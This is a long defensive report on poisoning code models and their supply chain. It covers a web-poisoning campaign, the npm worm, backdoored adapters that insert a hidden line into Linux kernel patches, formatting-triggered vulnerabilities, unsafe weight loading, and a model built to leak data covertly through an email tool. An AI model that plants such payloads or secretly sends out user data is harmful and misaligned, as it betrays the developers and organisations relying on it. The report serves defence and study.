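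Less of the poisoned text got through, with three public pipelines for web text keeping 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of it. Most of the rejections came from a single rule, which requires most words on a page to contain a letter. That rule rejected genuine technical documentation even more often. An organisation that wants documentation in its training data would have to relax the rule, which would let in the poisoned text too.

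### How far the campaign has spread

The known spread of Poison Fountain is tiny. Zhang and colleagues searched the first six months of 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many training sets start. They found 14 pages of Poison Fountain output, ten of code and four of text, all from the developer's own server. They knew of one independent website that had joined the campaign, but Common Crawl had no record of it.

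The true figure could be higher, because the team could check only addresses that people had disclosed, and AI companies do not publish what their crawlers fetch. The service generates a new response for each request, so nobody can search a dataset for a known copy of its output. StarCoder2's makers took their code from repositories rather than web pages, so Poison Fountain code would reach such a collection only if somebody uploaded it to a repository, and a tool that does this automatically already exists.

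Planted pages sometimes get into training sets. Zhang and colleagues searched FineWeb, a widely available set of web text, for output from Nepenthes, an older tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense. Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in two crawls from 2025, and one of them appeared in FineWeb. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) traces planted text from the web page through crawling and filtering into the finished model. In its experiments, the planted text affected what models wrote, including instruction-tuned models.

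Claims that Poison Fountain works appear in 39.5% of the forum's threads, but its effect on models has not been measured. Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on its output.

The 250-document result doesn't fill this gap. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that research on the practicality of poisoning inspired the campaign, but its pages differ from the documents Souly and colleagues used. Those documents all taught one response to one trigger, so their effects added up. Poison Fountain serves a different mistake each time, in many programming languages and with no common cue. Its errors would probably act more like the ordinary bad code already common in public repositories, and make a model somewhat worse if there were enough of them.

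The risk is greater for a small crawl than for a base model. Suppose a company fine-tunes on 5,000 pages of documentation, drawn equally from 20 websites. If one of those websites joins the campaign, up to 250 pages, or 5% of the set, may be faulty.

### Pages that change after someone has listed them

A website that joins such a campaign this year may have been harmless last year, when somebody added it to a list of good sources. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers can exploit this delay. Many large datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately, so whoever controls an address at the time of download decides what the user gets.

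An attacker can replace some of a dataset's images without breaking into anything, by buying expired domains that once hosted them. Carlini and colleagues checked ten image datasets. For $60, they could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large ones. For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten. Older datasets were easier targets because more of their domains had expired.

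The remedy is a content hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint. If the person who lists an address also records the hash, anyone who downloads the content later can recompute it and reject whatever doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues alerted their maintainers. But the checks also reject content with harmless changes, such as a resized image or a corrected spelling mistake on a documentation page.

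Their other attack needs only a few minutes of control. Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but the site's official copies capture each article at a predictable time. An edit made just before then stays in the copy even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimate, as cited by Souly and colleagues, that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way. Checking a hash won't reveal the edit, because the content was already bad when the copy was made. Carlini and colleagues recommend copying the articles in random order, or delaying a copy's release and applying the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime.

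An organisation that crawls documentation or public code can use the same measures on a smaller scale.

| Measure | Does it stop content that changes after listing? | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed snapshot: staff save a copy when they approve a source and train only on that copy | Yes | Anything already bad on the day of the copy |
| Content hash: staff record it at approval and check every later download | Yes | The same |
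| Source list: the crawler visits only approved websites and repositories | No | A domain that has changed hands; an owner who poisons his own pages |
| Delay before use | Only if somebody notices the change and reverses it in time | Pages that nobody moderates |

The snapshot and the hash serve much the same purpose. A snapshot is simpler for a company with a few thousand pages, which can store them all. The hash then shows that nobody has altered the stored copy. When a dataset is too large to pass around, the hash is the only option. In both cases, a hash computed after the download proves only that the file hasn't changed since then.

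Most public code repositories record changes with Git, which gives every saved version an identifier computed from its content. Naming the exact version in the source list protects against later changes. If the list names only the repository or its main branch, the organisation will download whatever is there at the time, including anything added by a new owner if the account has changed hands.

Waiting before training on a crawled page helps only if someone then downloads the page again, compares the two versions and finds out why they differ. If the page was vandalised when the crawler saved it, the saved copy stays vandalised however long the company waits. Checking again is worthwhile for Wikipedia or an actively maintained project, where other people are likely to have found the problem by then. It does little for an abandoned website and nothing against Poison Fountain, whose participants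 do not want to correct their pages.

A crawler may be able to detect Poison Fountain with a different comparison, by requesting the same documentation page twice within an hour. Of the 2,000 responses that Zhang and colleagues collected, 98% were unique, so a participating website should return two quite different texts. The crawler could also compare what it receives with what an ordinary browser shows. These checks follow from how the service works, but they are untested, and the developer could change the service to defeat them. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching the forums where people disclose participating addresses. For everything else, they recommend checking the content, for example whether the interfaces that the code calls exist and whether the program does what it should.

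All these measures work only if the organisation controls the crawl. An organisation that downloads base weights cannot control what data their maker collected. It can at most ask the maker for a dataset manifest, which records the sources and their hashes.

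## Outside code inside internal repositories: the Shai-Hulud package worm

An organisation that trains only on its own repositories may not realise that they usually contain code its staff didn't write, such as copied libraries, contractors' changes and code from AI assistants. In late 2025, malware called Shai-Hulud gave strangers access to private repositories after a single developer installed an infected package.

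### How the worm spread

JavaScript programmers share code as packages through npm, a public registry. Most packages depend on others, which npm installs along with them. A package may also contain a script that runs during installation. Shai-Hulud was a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next, and it hid in these scripts.

CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the American government's cybersecurity agency, describes how the worm worked. It searched an infected developer's machine for credentials, especially access tokens for GitHub and keys for the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It sent them to the attacker and also posted them in a public GitHub repository. Then it logged in to npm as that developer, added malicious code to the developer's other packages and published them as new versions, which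 could infect anyone who installed them.

On 16 September 2025, Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, reported that the worm had infected at least 187 packages. A week later, CISA put the number at over 500. A second version followed in November and, according to the software company Trigger.dev, also infected more than 500 packages.

The worm could spread through automated builds. Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis* explains how the November version reached Postman, which makes tools for testing programming interfaces. An automated build started for a repository without a proper lockfile, the file that fixes the exact version of every package, so the build installed infected versions of packages that Postman's software depends on. The build also had access to an npm publishing token, which the worm used to publish three infected versions of each of 17 Postman packages within fifteen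 minutes. *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, estimates that only 23% of the November infections were on developers' own machines, so protecting laptops alone would have missed most of them.

### What the attackers could read and change

In November, the worm created tens of thousands of repositories to hold stolen data. Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted over 25,000 of these malicious repositories, belonging to about 350 users, and Wiz later collected over 30,000. These figures do not measure how many codebases the worm infected.

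In September, the worm also exposed private code by copying organisations' private repositories into public ones under personal accounts, according to Wiz. UpGuard's *Identifying Companies Affected by the Shai-Hulud NPM Supply Chain Attack* (2025) searched an archive of public GitHub events and found 207 repositories with the worm's labels, belonging to 37 users. Of these, 175 had the label the worm generally gave to existing repositories it made public. One user had exposed 50 repositories bearing an employer's name. The total is probably too low, since earlier reports put the number at over 700 and Wiz warns that the archive can lose up to half its records under some conditions.

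Stolen code could help someone poison a model later. Schuster and colleagues needed text characteristic of a project's files to target that project, and outsiders don't normally know such text when the project is private.

For training data, however, the worm's write access matters more than its thefts. The September version used stolen GitHub tokens to add an automation file to every repository it could reach. The file was meant to steal more credentials, and a pipeline that collects only C and C++ code, as IBM's did, would ignore it. But the worm had written to private repositories without anyone's approval, and it could have added source code that such a pipeline would collect.

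Trigger.dev has published an account of what one intruder did with such access. An engineer installed an infected package on the evening of 24 November. About two hours later, the intruder began copying the company's public and private repositories with the engineer's credentials. The logs record 669 copying operations, some probably repeats. The intruder had access for 17 hours before doing anything visible and watched the engineer's activity for part of that time. Then, within ten minutes, the intruder overwrote 199 branches (parallel versions of the code) in 16 repositories. Staff noticed after about five minutes because notifications flooded a chat channel, and they removed the account four minutes later. Restoring the branches took seven hours.

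A training job that copied those repositories during the seven hours could have collected the intruder's files. The vandalism was conspicuous, but a few small additions during the preceding 17 hours would have caused far fewer notifications.

### Similar attacks in 2026

A new wave of attacks began on 11 May 2026 with TanStack, a family of widely used JavaScript packages, according to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud*. The worm's source code appeared on GitHub the next day. TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* reports that on 19 May, attackers published 639 infected versions of 323 packages in one hour. It also names OpenAI among the companies that had confirmed exposure to the campaign.

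The attacker also took about 3,800 internal repositories from GitHub after an employee's device ran a doctored editor extension, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026). GitHub assessed that the attacker had only copied code out, according to its statement quoted in Help Net Security's *TeamPCP breached GitHub’s internal codebase via poisoned VS Code extension* (2026).

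In a campaign called Megalodon, the attackers made 5,718 malicious commits (saved changes) to 5,561 GitHub repositories within six hours (The Hacker News, 2026). That is many times the 160 files that poisoned the CodeGen models, but it averages about one commit per repository, so most owners probably received only a few.

Another worm, ChainDrop, followed in August. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, gives over 400 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives over 1,300 on the same day. In September, an old Shai-Hulud payload reappeared in four package releases despite npm's malware scanning, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*

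The attackers mainly wanted credentials. They gained the access needed to poison an internal dataset used for training a model, but none of these alerts and incident reports contains evidence that they did so. Poisoning would have been easy to miss, however, because the investigators were looking for stolen credentials and infected packages, and a poisoned model might not misbehave until months later.

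### Copied packages and mirrored projects

Outside code can enter an internal repository through a break-in or in other ways, most of which are part of normal work. For each way, an organisation can set an admission rule, a condition that a file must meet before it enters the training set.

Programmers often copy an outside library into their own repository so that a build doesn't depend on a download. They call this vendoring, and one vendored library can add thousands of files. The simplest rule is to exclude vendored directories, many of which have standard names, from the training data. The model then learns less about how the libraries work, but it still learns how staff use them, which matters more for completing the organisation's own code. The rule misses library code that someone has pasted into an ordinary folder. Comparing the repository's files with the published packages would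 find exact copies.

An organisation that wants to keep a vendored library in its training data has to inspect the copy it holds. Reading the project's public source code isn't enough, because the published package can differ from it, as GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) points out. An attacker can use build steps and installation scripts to add something that reviewers of the source never see.

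Many organisations also keep mirrored forks, internal copies of outside projects that may update automatically. Automatic copying can spread malware. In November, a mirroring program copied an infected release by the analytics company PostHog from npm to Maven, a registry for Java packages. Wiz saw no active spread in Maven.

The safest rule is to exclude mirrors from the training data and include only the changes that staff have made to them. This requires keeping a list of all mirrors, and a model learns less from isolated changes than from whole files. A less strict alternative is to train on a frozen, reviewed copy of each mirror. The working mirror can still receive security fixes, since only the training copy has to stay frozen.

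### Contractors and forged names

Contractors can write to internal repositories, so the safety of their code depends on who checks it. A commit's author name doesn't reliably show who wrote it, because Git lets people enter any name. The commits that vandalised Trigger.dev's branches bore the name of Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. The Megalodon attackers chose names that suggested automated build accounts. Florescu (2026) reports in *The Bot That Never Was* that a worm put the same malicious commit into five of his open-source repositories in June 2026, under the name of GitHub's automation service. A filter that accepted commits by familiar bot names might have let it through.

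Signed commits solve this problem. The author's computer signs each commit with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A forged name fails the check, but someone who has stolen the key can pass it. The May attack on TanStack also shows that a valid signature proves where code came from, but not that it is safe. The attackers made the project's genuine release process publish their code, so the infected packages came with valid attestations, which are signed records of how a package was built.

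Requiring a second reviewer limits what an attacker can do with a single stolen account. GitHub can refuse changes to a protected branch unless another person has approved them. Some of Trigger.dev's branches were protected, and GitHub rejected four of the intruder's attempts to overwrite them. The company has since protected every repository with meaningful code.

Review takes time and delays urgent repairs, and a patient attacker may gain the reviewers' trust. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* reports that an outsider compromised XZ Utils, a compression tool, after pressuring its maintainer over a long period to hand over access. The reviewer of a contractor's code should therefore be an employee rather than another contractor from the same firm.

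Most commits in a ten-year-old repository probably have no signature, so excluding unsigned commits could remove most of the training data. The organisation can instead accept everything committed before a fixed date, but it then has to trust code that nobody has checked under the new rule.

The organisation should also be able to remove one account's commits from the training data later. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that a malicious commit to a Microsoft repository came from a contributor account that attackers had already used in May.

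### Waiting after a merge

Waiting between merging a change into the main code and training on it gives other people time to discover an attack. Trigger.dev now refuses npm packages less than three days old. That delay would have been long enough to keep out Postman's compromised packages. Chehab says they were online for about six hours, although in his own timeline npm removed the last of them almost eleven hours after the worm began publishing.

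A three-day wait is not always enough. In an update of 10 June 2026, Florescu wrote that most of the repositories hit by the June worm were still infected a week later. An organisation that fine-tunes every few months can wait 30 days, though its model won't know about interfaces that staff introduced in the past month.

The waiting period should start when the server records the merge, because the author of a commit can enter a false date. When it ends, the pipeline has to check whether staff have reversed the change or reported the account that made it, just as it has to check for corrections to crawled pages.

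### Code from other companies' models

When a developer uses an outside AI assistant, the assistant's code enters the repository under the developer's name and signature. Once a reviewer has approved it and 30 days have passed, it satisfies all the rules above. The code may still reproduce a flaw that the assistant's model learned from poisoned data. The organisation cannot inspect that model's weights and may not know which version wrote the code.

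An organisation can require developers to tag machine-written code when they commit it, so that the training pipeline can exclude that code or send it for further checks. Some coding agents add a note to the commit message automatically, but code accepted from a completion tool in an editor usually carries no mark, so developers have to tag it themselves. Excluding all tagged code also removes more training data as staff use assistants more. If assistants write most of the new code, the model will learn mainly from old code.

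Akamai found that the May 2026 worm also installed itself in the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where it survived the removal of the infected package. Akamai describes this as a way to stay on the machine and doesn't report that the worm changed the agent's code. Still, an organisation would be wise to keep code from an infected machine out of the training set until someone has reviewed it.

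Synthetic examples, written by another company's model for instruction tuning, carry a greater risk of repeated mistakes. A single model may write thousands of answers, and if it has learned an insecure coding pattern, that pattern can appear in many of them. Staff should tag each batch with the model's name and version and keep it in a separate file so that they can remove it later. Answers should enter the training set only after they pass tests.

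Writing the tests takes work, but reading a random sample of answers is a weak substitute. If 20 of 10,000 answers contain a payload, a reviewer who reads 200 chosen at random has about a 33% chance of seeing at least one, and may not recognise it.

### Logged completions

A completion tool can record which suggestions developers accept. These logs are attractive training data because they show what developers wanted in real situations. But if the model is poisoned, training it on these logs can feed its own output back into it.

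If developers accept 40,000 suggestions in three months and 0.5% of them contain a payload, the log will contain 200 harmful examples, each apparently approved by a member of staff. Training on these examples can make the model more likely to suggest the payload in similar situations, so the next log may contain more of them. How fast the number would grow depends on how often developers reject bad suggestions. Acceptance is poor evidence that code is safe, since most programmers in Yan and colleagues' small study accepted insecure code.

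Training on an agent's logs is riskier still, because they may include the web pages and issue reports that the agent read. Text that could otherwise influence only one session then becomes part of the training data.

The organisation should keep completion logs out of training unless someone other than the developer who accepted the code has reviewed it. This gives up an easy source of examples, although the organisation can still use the logs to measure how often developers accept suggestions. Accepted suggestions can still reach the training data through the repository, where they normally end up as part of ordinary commits, so the tagging rule has to cover output from the organisation's own model too.

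### A worked example

Suppose a company keeps all its code in one repository of 20,000 files, and 200 of these contain poisoned code from various outside sources. The company applies the rules in the order shown. The numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence of which rule works best in practice.

| Rule | Files removed | Poisoned files among them | Files left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude vendored directories | 8,000 | 120 | 12,000 |
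| Exclude mirrored forks | 2,500 | 30 | 9,500 |
| Require a signed commit and a second reviewer | 700 | 15 | 8,800 |
| Wait 30 days after merge | 300 | 5 | 8,500 |
| Exclude files tagged as machine-written | 1,500 | 10 | 7,000 |

The company also leaves out its completion logs, which are not part of the repository. It has excluded 65% of its files, but most were outside libraries and mirrors that it had little reason to imitate. The greater loss is the 2,500 files that the last three rules removed, nearly all of them harmless.

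Twenty poisoned files remain. Employees copied their code from an outside assistant or a forum, pasted it into their own work without a tag and signed the commits, which colleagues approved more than a month ago. Every rule in the table relies on a file's location, history or label, and none of these looks suspicious for the remaining files, so only a check of the code itself could find them.

Reducing the number of files from 200 to 20 could still make the attack fail, since Yang and colleagues' code-repair backdoor failed with too few poisoned examples. But 20 samples were enough for Wang and colleagues' simpler backdoor.

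## Downloaded weights with a hidden behaviour: one test on five open models

An organisation can check every file in its own repositories and still start from a model that somebody has trained to misbehave. The rules for admitting internal code cannot prevent this.

In July 2026, the security company AISLE published Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a test of how hard such tampering is. Mada took five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and trained an adapter for each. With its adapter, a model was meant to repair security bugs normally in every project except the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In kernel code, it was meant to repair the bug and also add a harmless line that prints a short message to the system log. This line stood in for a payload.

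Two of the models came from Alibaba and one each from OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. They ranged from 8 to 117 billion parameters and differed a good deal in design. The smallest was a Granite model, from the same family as one of the models IBM's team adapted to private code.

### Results on 941 prompts

Each test prompt contained a bug report and the faulty code, and asked the model for a patch. All five models gave the same result:

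| Code to repair | Prompts | Patches with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel files whose paths appeared in training | 150 | 100% |
| Four kernel files kept out of training | 463 | 100% |
| Other C projects, including other operating-system kernels | 162 | 0% |
| Other languages and real production fixes | 166 | 0% |

The models never wrote the marker without the adapters. With the adapters, they still fixed the bug every time, and the marker typically appeared four lines into the function, where it looked like a forgotten debugging statement. A reviewer who checked only whether the patch fixed the bug would have approved it.

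Mada worked alone with a single graphics processor. Training took 14 minutes for IBM's model and a few hours for the larger of Alibaba's two. Mada puts the computing cost at about $30, which excludes the work of preparing the training examples. Most runs used 2,500 examples from a pool of about 10,000.

AISLE benefits from an alarming result because it sells an on-premises security platform and advertises the platform's resistance to backdoored models. The test's 463 prompts on unseen code came from only four files, and the two patches AISLE published repair six-line functions. Mada thinks the models recognised the kernel by its file paths and coding style, but the published results don't show how much each contributed. A score of 0% also doesn't rule out rare leaks. If the 328 prompts on other code were independent, a model that added the marker in 0.9% of such cases would still have a 5%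 chance of never doing so in the test.

The marker was also the same line every time. A real payload would have to fit the surrounding code and look harmless, which is harder to learn. Mada writes that a model could learn to insert complex vulnerabilities, but this test didn't cover that.

### Controlling the whole training run

Someone who slips files into another organisation's dataset cannot expect a 100% success rate. Mada chose every training example and decided how long to train, and anyone in that position can also test the model and start again if the attack works poorly. A stranger who publishes a poisoned repository can do none of this. Even the best attack that Aghakhani and colleagues tested succeeded on fewer than half of the prompts.

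For someone who tampers with weights, the hard part is persuading an organisation to install them. In Mada's scenario, an adapter on a public hub is advertised as improving a popular model for some purpose.

If the download is an adapter, the organisation can run the same prompts with it switched on and off and compare the answers. If it is a complete set of altered weights, the organisation needs the original model for the comparison and has to trust the uploader about which model that was. In either case, the prompts have to contain the trigger. Mada therefore recommends testing a model on the kind of code an attacker would most want to target. A company that writes kernel drivers could have found AISLE's backdoor with its first realistic prompt, if somebody had noticed the extra line. One that writes only web applications might never have seen the backdoor, but it wouldn't have affected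 that company's code either.

A trigger can be broader than the attacker intended. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) backdoored an adapter for a small model that detects prompt injection. The training trigger was a reference to one specific RFC, a numbered document of the kind that defines internet standards, but the adapter reacted to references to any RFC. Testers are more likely to find such a broad trigger by accident.

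### Code formatting as a trigger

Many developers use an automatic formatter, which adjusts line breaks, indentation and spacing to follow a fixed style. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) used such a style as a trigger. The attacker doesn't need to alter anyone's prompts, because the developer's own editor adds the trigger. They found that 68% of the top Python repositories they reviewed on GitHub enforced a code style on contributions.

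Their attacker fine-tunes an open model, uploads it as a secure coding assistant and waits for developers to adopt it. This attacker therefore also controls the entire training run. The attack needs much more data than Mada did, between 13,638 and 32,706 training examples for each weakness. The main model was the larger of the two Alibaba models in AISLE's test.

The team poisoned it separately for five weaknesses and measured how often its completions contained them. Three had appeared in the earlier CodeGen experiments, and the other two were unchecked input and command injection, where text from a user ends up in a command that the operating system runs. Each cell gives the rate with the trigger, then the rate without it.

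| Weakness | Programs written by a model | Real programs suited to the weakness | Real programs chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked input | 94.9% / 3.2% | 90.9% / 5.8% | 46.8% / 1.4% |
| Path traversal | 87.6% / 12.8% | 64.8% / 5.4% | 29.8% / 0.0% |
| Command injection | 93.0% / 24.4% | 80.9% / 3.6% | 30.8% / 0.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 94.1% / 17.7% | 95.2% / 9.5% | 83.2% / 0.6% |
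| SQL injection | 67.2% / 25.3% | 35.3% / 1.1% | 1.0% / 0.0% |

The often-quoted 95% success rate therefore applies to particular weaknesses in programs suited to them. Rates were lower on random programs, probably because many of them have no place for the weakness. For example, SQL injection is hardly possible in a script that never queries a database.

The rates without the trigger look high in the first column, but the original model also wrote insecure code on those prompts. For path traversal it did so 29.3% of the time, more than twice as often as the poisoned model. In a security test where none of the code had the trigger's formatting, the poisoned model would have looked safer than the original.

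The poisoning was easier to detect with general coding tests. Tran and colleagues report an average loss of 5.4%, but the scores they list for the individual models show a larger drop. The original model solved 85.4% of the HumanEval problems, while the five poisoned versions averaged 6.0 percentage points lower. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the average drop was 7.6 points. The version poisoned for SQL injection lost 11.6 points on HumanEval, or about 19 of the 164 problems. An organisation that ran both tests on the original and the download would see the difference, although an uploader could pass it off as a side effect of specialisation.

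The team put an instruction to avoid the weakness in front of each prompt, but no rate changed by more than half a point. They also trained a smaller model further on 8,000 secure programs, and most of the backdoor remained.

Static analysis was much more useful than it appears from these results. The team counted a completion as insecure only if CodeQL flagged it, so a defender running the same CodeQL rules would have found every insecure completion in the table. The rules must be run on the whole program, though. Tran and colleagues inserted each completion into its file before scanning it. A tool that checks only the suggested lines may lack the context it needs. The team also reports that the attack still worked against CodeShield, another tool for checking generated code.

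An organisation could look for this kind of trigger by formatting the same few hundred prompts in several common styles and counting the insecure completions for each. Most of the differences in the table would be easy to see this way. Nobody seems to have tested this as a defence, and it would fail if the testers left out the style that acts as the trigger.

### An experiment with ten examples

Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the static analysis company Semgrep, reported in July 2026 that she had backdoored an open-weight model with far less material. The French article *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* quotes her description of the work from social media. She first tested whether fine-tuning could make a model switch from one JavaScript variable-naming convention to another. It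 could, even when she specifically told the model to keep to the old convention. She then planted what she calls a real backdoor.

According to the technology news site Digital Trends, ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model reliably write code with a remote code execution flaw, which lets an outsider run programs on the victim's computer. Paxton-Fear spent about an hour and less than $100 on the work. She also found larger models easier to poison, as Bowen and colleagues had in most of their experiments.

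Neither article names the model, describes a trigger, or gives the size of the training set, the number of test prompts or the success rate. The figure of ten examples therefore can't be compared with the 250 documents in the pretraining study. Ten examples can have a large effect if they make up most of a small training set, or if the trainer repeats them often enough. It is reasonable to conclude that someone who controls the training needs few examples, but not that ten files hidden in another organisation's data would have the same effect.

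Semgrep, Paxton-Fear's employer, acknowledges in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (10 July 2026) that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model.

A tampered model can also leak data that an organisation hoped to keep private by hosting the model itself. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) criticises the assumption that a model is safe because it runs on the company's own machines, since an agent can leak data through its tools. The French article describes a model Kaplan built to demonstrate this. When someone uses it for drug discovery, it sends data out through an email tool without the user noticing. If a coding agent can send email or publish packages, a backdoor could use those tools similarly, so the agent should have only the tools it needs.

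### Code that runs when a model is loaded

All these backdoors do their damage through what the model writes. A download can also contain ordinary malicious code that attacks the machine loading it. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* explains that people who download a model often get both the weights and the code needed to run them.

A weight file can itself contain malicious code. Many older weight files use pickle, Python's general format for saving data. A pickle file can contain instructions that Python carries out as it opens the file, so opening it can start a program before the model produces any output.

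Malicious code can also arrive as separate scripts. If standard software doesn't support a model's design, its publisher supplies Python files that build it. The widely used transformers library runs them if the user turns on an option called `trust_remote_code`. The scripts then have the same access to the machine as any other program the user starts. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found persistent confusion in developer discussions about what this option allows.

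Siddiq and colleagues counted how many model repositories contain custom code. On Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models, 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories did, or 1.74%. The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope. Two much smaller hubs had 42 repositories between them, all with custom code.

The share is much higher among models that organisations are likely to want. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) surveyed the 60 most-liked large text-generation models on Hugging Face and found that nearly half require users to run the publisher's code. Popular models often have new designs that standard software may not yet support.

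Most of this code is legitimate. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the software company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, less than 0.04%. Badly written code is more common. Semgrep's scanner flagged 4.6% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, most often for opening saved data unsafely.

A clean scan result on a hub is weak evidence that the scripts are safe, because the scanners mainly inspect saved model files. Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners that Hugging Face uses, including ClamAV and PickleScan, and none reported anything in the code that runs during loading. According to Li and colleagues, no hub runs custom code in isolation from the rest of the user's machine.

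An attacker can exploit this without building a new model. Siddiq and colleagues describe someone copying a good model, changing its script and offering the result as an improved version. An attacker could also take over a trusted publisher's account or replace a machine's saved copy of a model. The replaced copy can run malicious code each time someone loads the model, even if the machine is offline.

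### From a loading script to the training data

A malicious script can change any file that the user running it can change. If those files include the training data, the script can add poisoned examples after the organisation has finished its checks. Read-only access to the data would normally prevent this, and comparing the dataset's hashes before and after training would reveal it.

Li and colleagues demonstrated an attack that leaves the files untouched. The publisher's code defines how the model processes text, so it runs at every step of fine-tuning. Their version of this code searched the private training data for passwords, access keys and similar secrets. When it found one, it created extra training examples in the computer's memory that trained the model to reveal the secret when given a certain query. The victim controlled the dataset and the training scripts, and the training machine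 had no outgoing network connection.

Once the model was in service, the attacker could query it for the secrets. The main experiments used a three-billion-parameter Llama model on three tasks, including code generation. Li and colleagues report that the attack recovered secrets character for character more than 98% of the time. The model still performed its intended task well, and the training loss looked normal.

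The researchers did not try to make the model write insecure code. But a script that can add examples containing passwords could presumably add examples containing a payload, and no filter would find those examples because they never exist as files. For an on-premises code model, a payload may be a greater danger than stolen secrets. An outsider usually can't query an internal model to collect the secrets, but a poisoned model delivers its payload to developers without any help from the attacker.

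### Loading a model safely

Organisations can avoid much of this risk by accepting weights only in a safe format. Safetensors, the best-known one, stores the numbers without executable code. It doesn't stop separate scripts from running, so the option to run remote code has to stay off as well.

Refusing all remote code would exclude nearly half of the popular models that Li and colleagues surveyed. Sometimes an organisation can wait until a standard library supports the model's design. Otherwise, staff can review the publisher's scripts, save the approved version and load only that. Review can still miss an attack, as Li and colleagues report that theirs also got past code audits.

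If a model is available only as a pickle file, staff can open it on an isolated machine with no network connection, passwords or training data. They convert the weights to a safe format there, transfer only the converted file and wipe the machine. Isolation limits what the publisher's scripts can do during loading, but the scripts must not be copied to the training machine. The attack by Li and colleagues needed no network and would work just as well there.

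The organisation should then record a hash of every file it has approved and refuse anything that doesn't match, as it would for crawled pages. These files include adapters and configuration files as well as the weights. Each machine should repeat the check on its saved copies, since an attacker may have replaced one.

flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* makes a good case for such pinning. A hostile fine-tune of a well-known model is a new file with a new hash, so it cannot reach users who have pinned the original. Pinning does nothing, however, for an organisation that picks the hostile version in the first place, as developers do in the scenario of Tran and colleagues.

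Compressed models need particular care. Many organisations can't run the full-sized weights, and Siddiq and colleagues attribute part of the growth in Hugging Face repositories to compressed versions of newly released models. Compression changes a file's hash, so a user can't tell from the hash whether the person who compressed the model changed anything else. It's safer to download the maker's original weights and compress them in-house, although this takes a machine that can handle them.

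A hash shows that a file is the one the organisation approved. A signature also ties it to a publisher. According to tianpan.co's *Sign Your Weights* (2026), the model-signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) reached version 1.0 in April 2025, together with a specification from Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. Signing helps most when someone takes over a publisher's account on a hub. The intruder can upload new weights but can't sign them if the publisher keeps its private key somewhere else. The organisation also has to know which key belongs to the publisher and reject unsigned files.

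As with the infected TanStack packages, however, a valid signature proves only who published the weights and that nobody has changed them since. The weights may still contain a backdoor. Mada could have signed all five adapters, and every signature would have been valid. A maker could also sign a model without knowing that it had learned a backdoor from poisoned web pages. To assess that risk, somebody would have to examine how the maker collected the data and trained the model. Semgrep wants independent auditors to do this, but they would need far more access than makers give them now.

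## Screening code before training: The Stack v2 and later detection methods

Most makers of downloadable code models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check how they screened it. BigCode, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, did publish The Stack v2, the dataset it built and used to train its StarCoder2 models. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the screening process in enough detail for an organisation to copy the useful steps and see the gaps.

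### How BigCode selected the files

The Stack v2 team started from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code. It took the latest version of the main branch of every GitHub repository in the archive and kept files with a permissive licence or no licence. The result was 3.28 billion unique files from 104.2 million repositories, according to the dataset's description page, BigCode's *the-stack-v2*. The team set no minimum number of stars, so a stranger's repository did not need to look popular to be included.

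The next step removed near-duplicates. A program cut each file into overlapping runs of five tokens and measured how many runs two files had in common. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of runs in the two files, their overlap is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two files have 100 runs each and share 90 of them, they contain 110 distinct runs in total, so their overlap is 90/110, or 0.82. The team treated files with an overlap of 0.7 or more as duplicates and kept one file from each group. To avoid comparing billions of pairs, the program estimated the overlap from short fingerprints.

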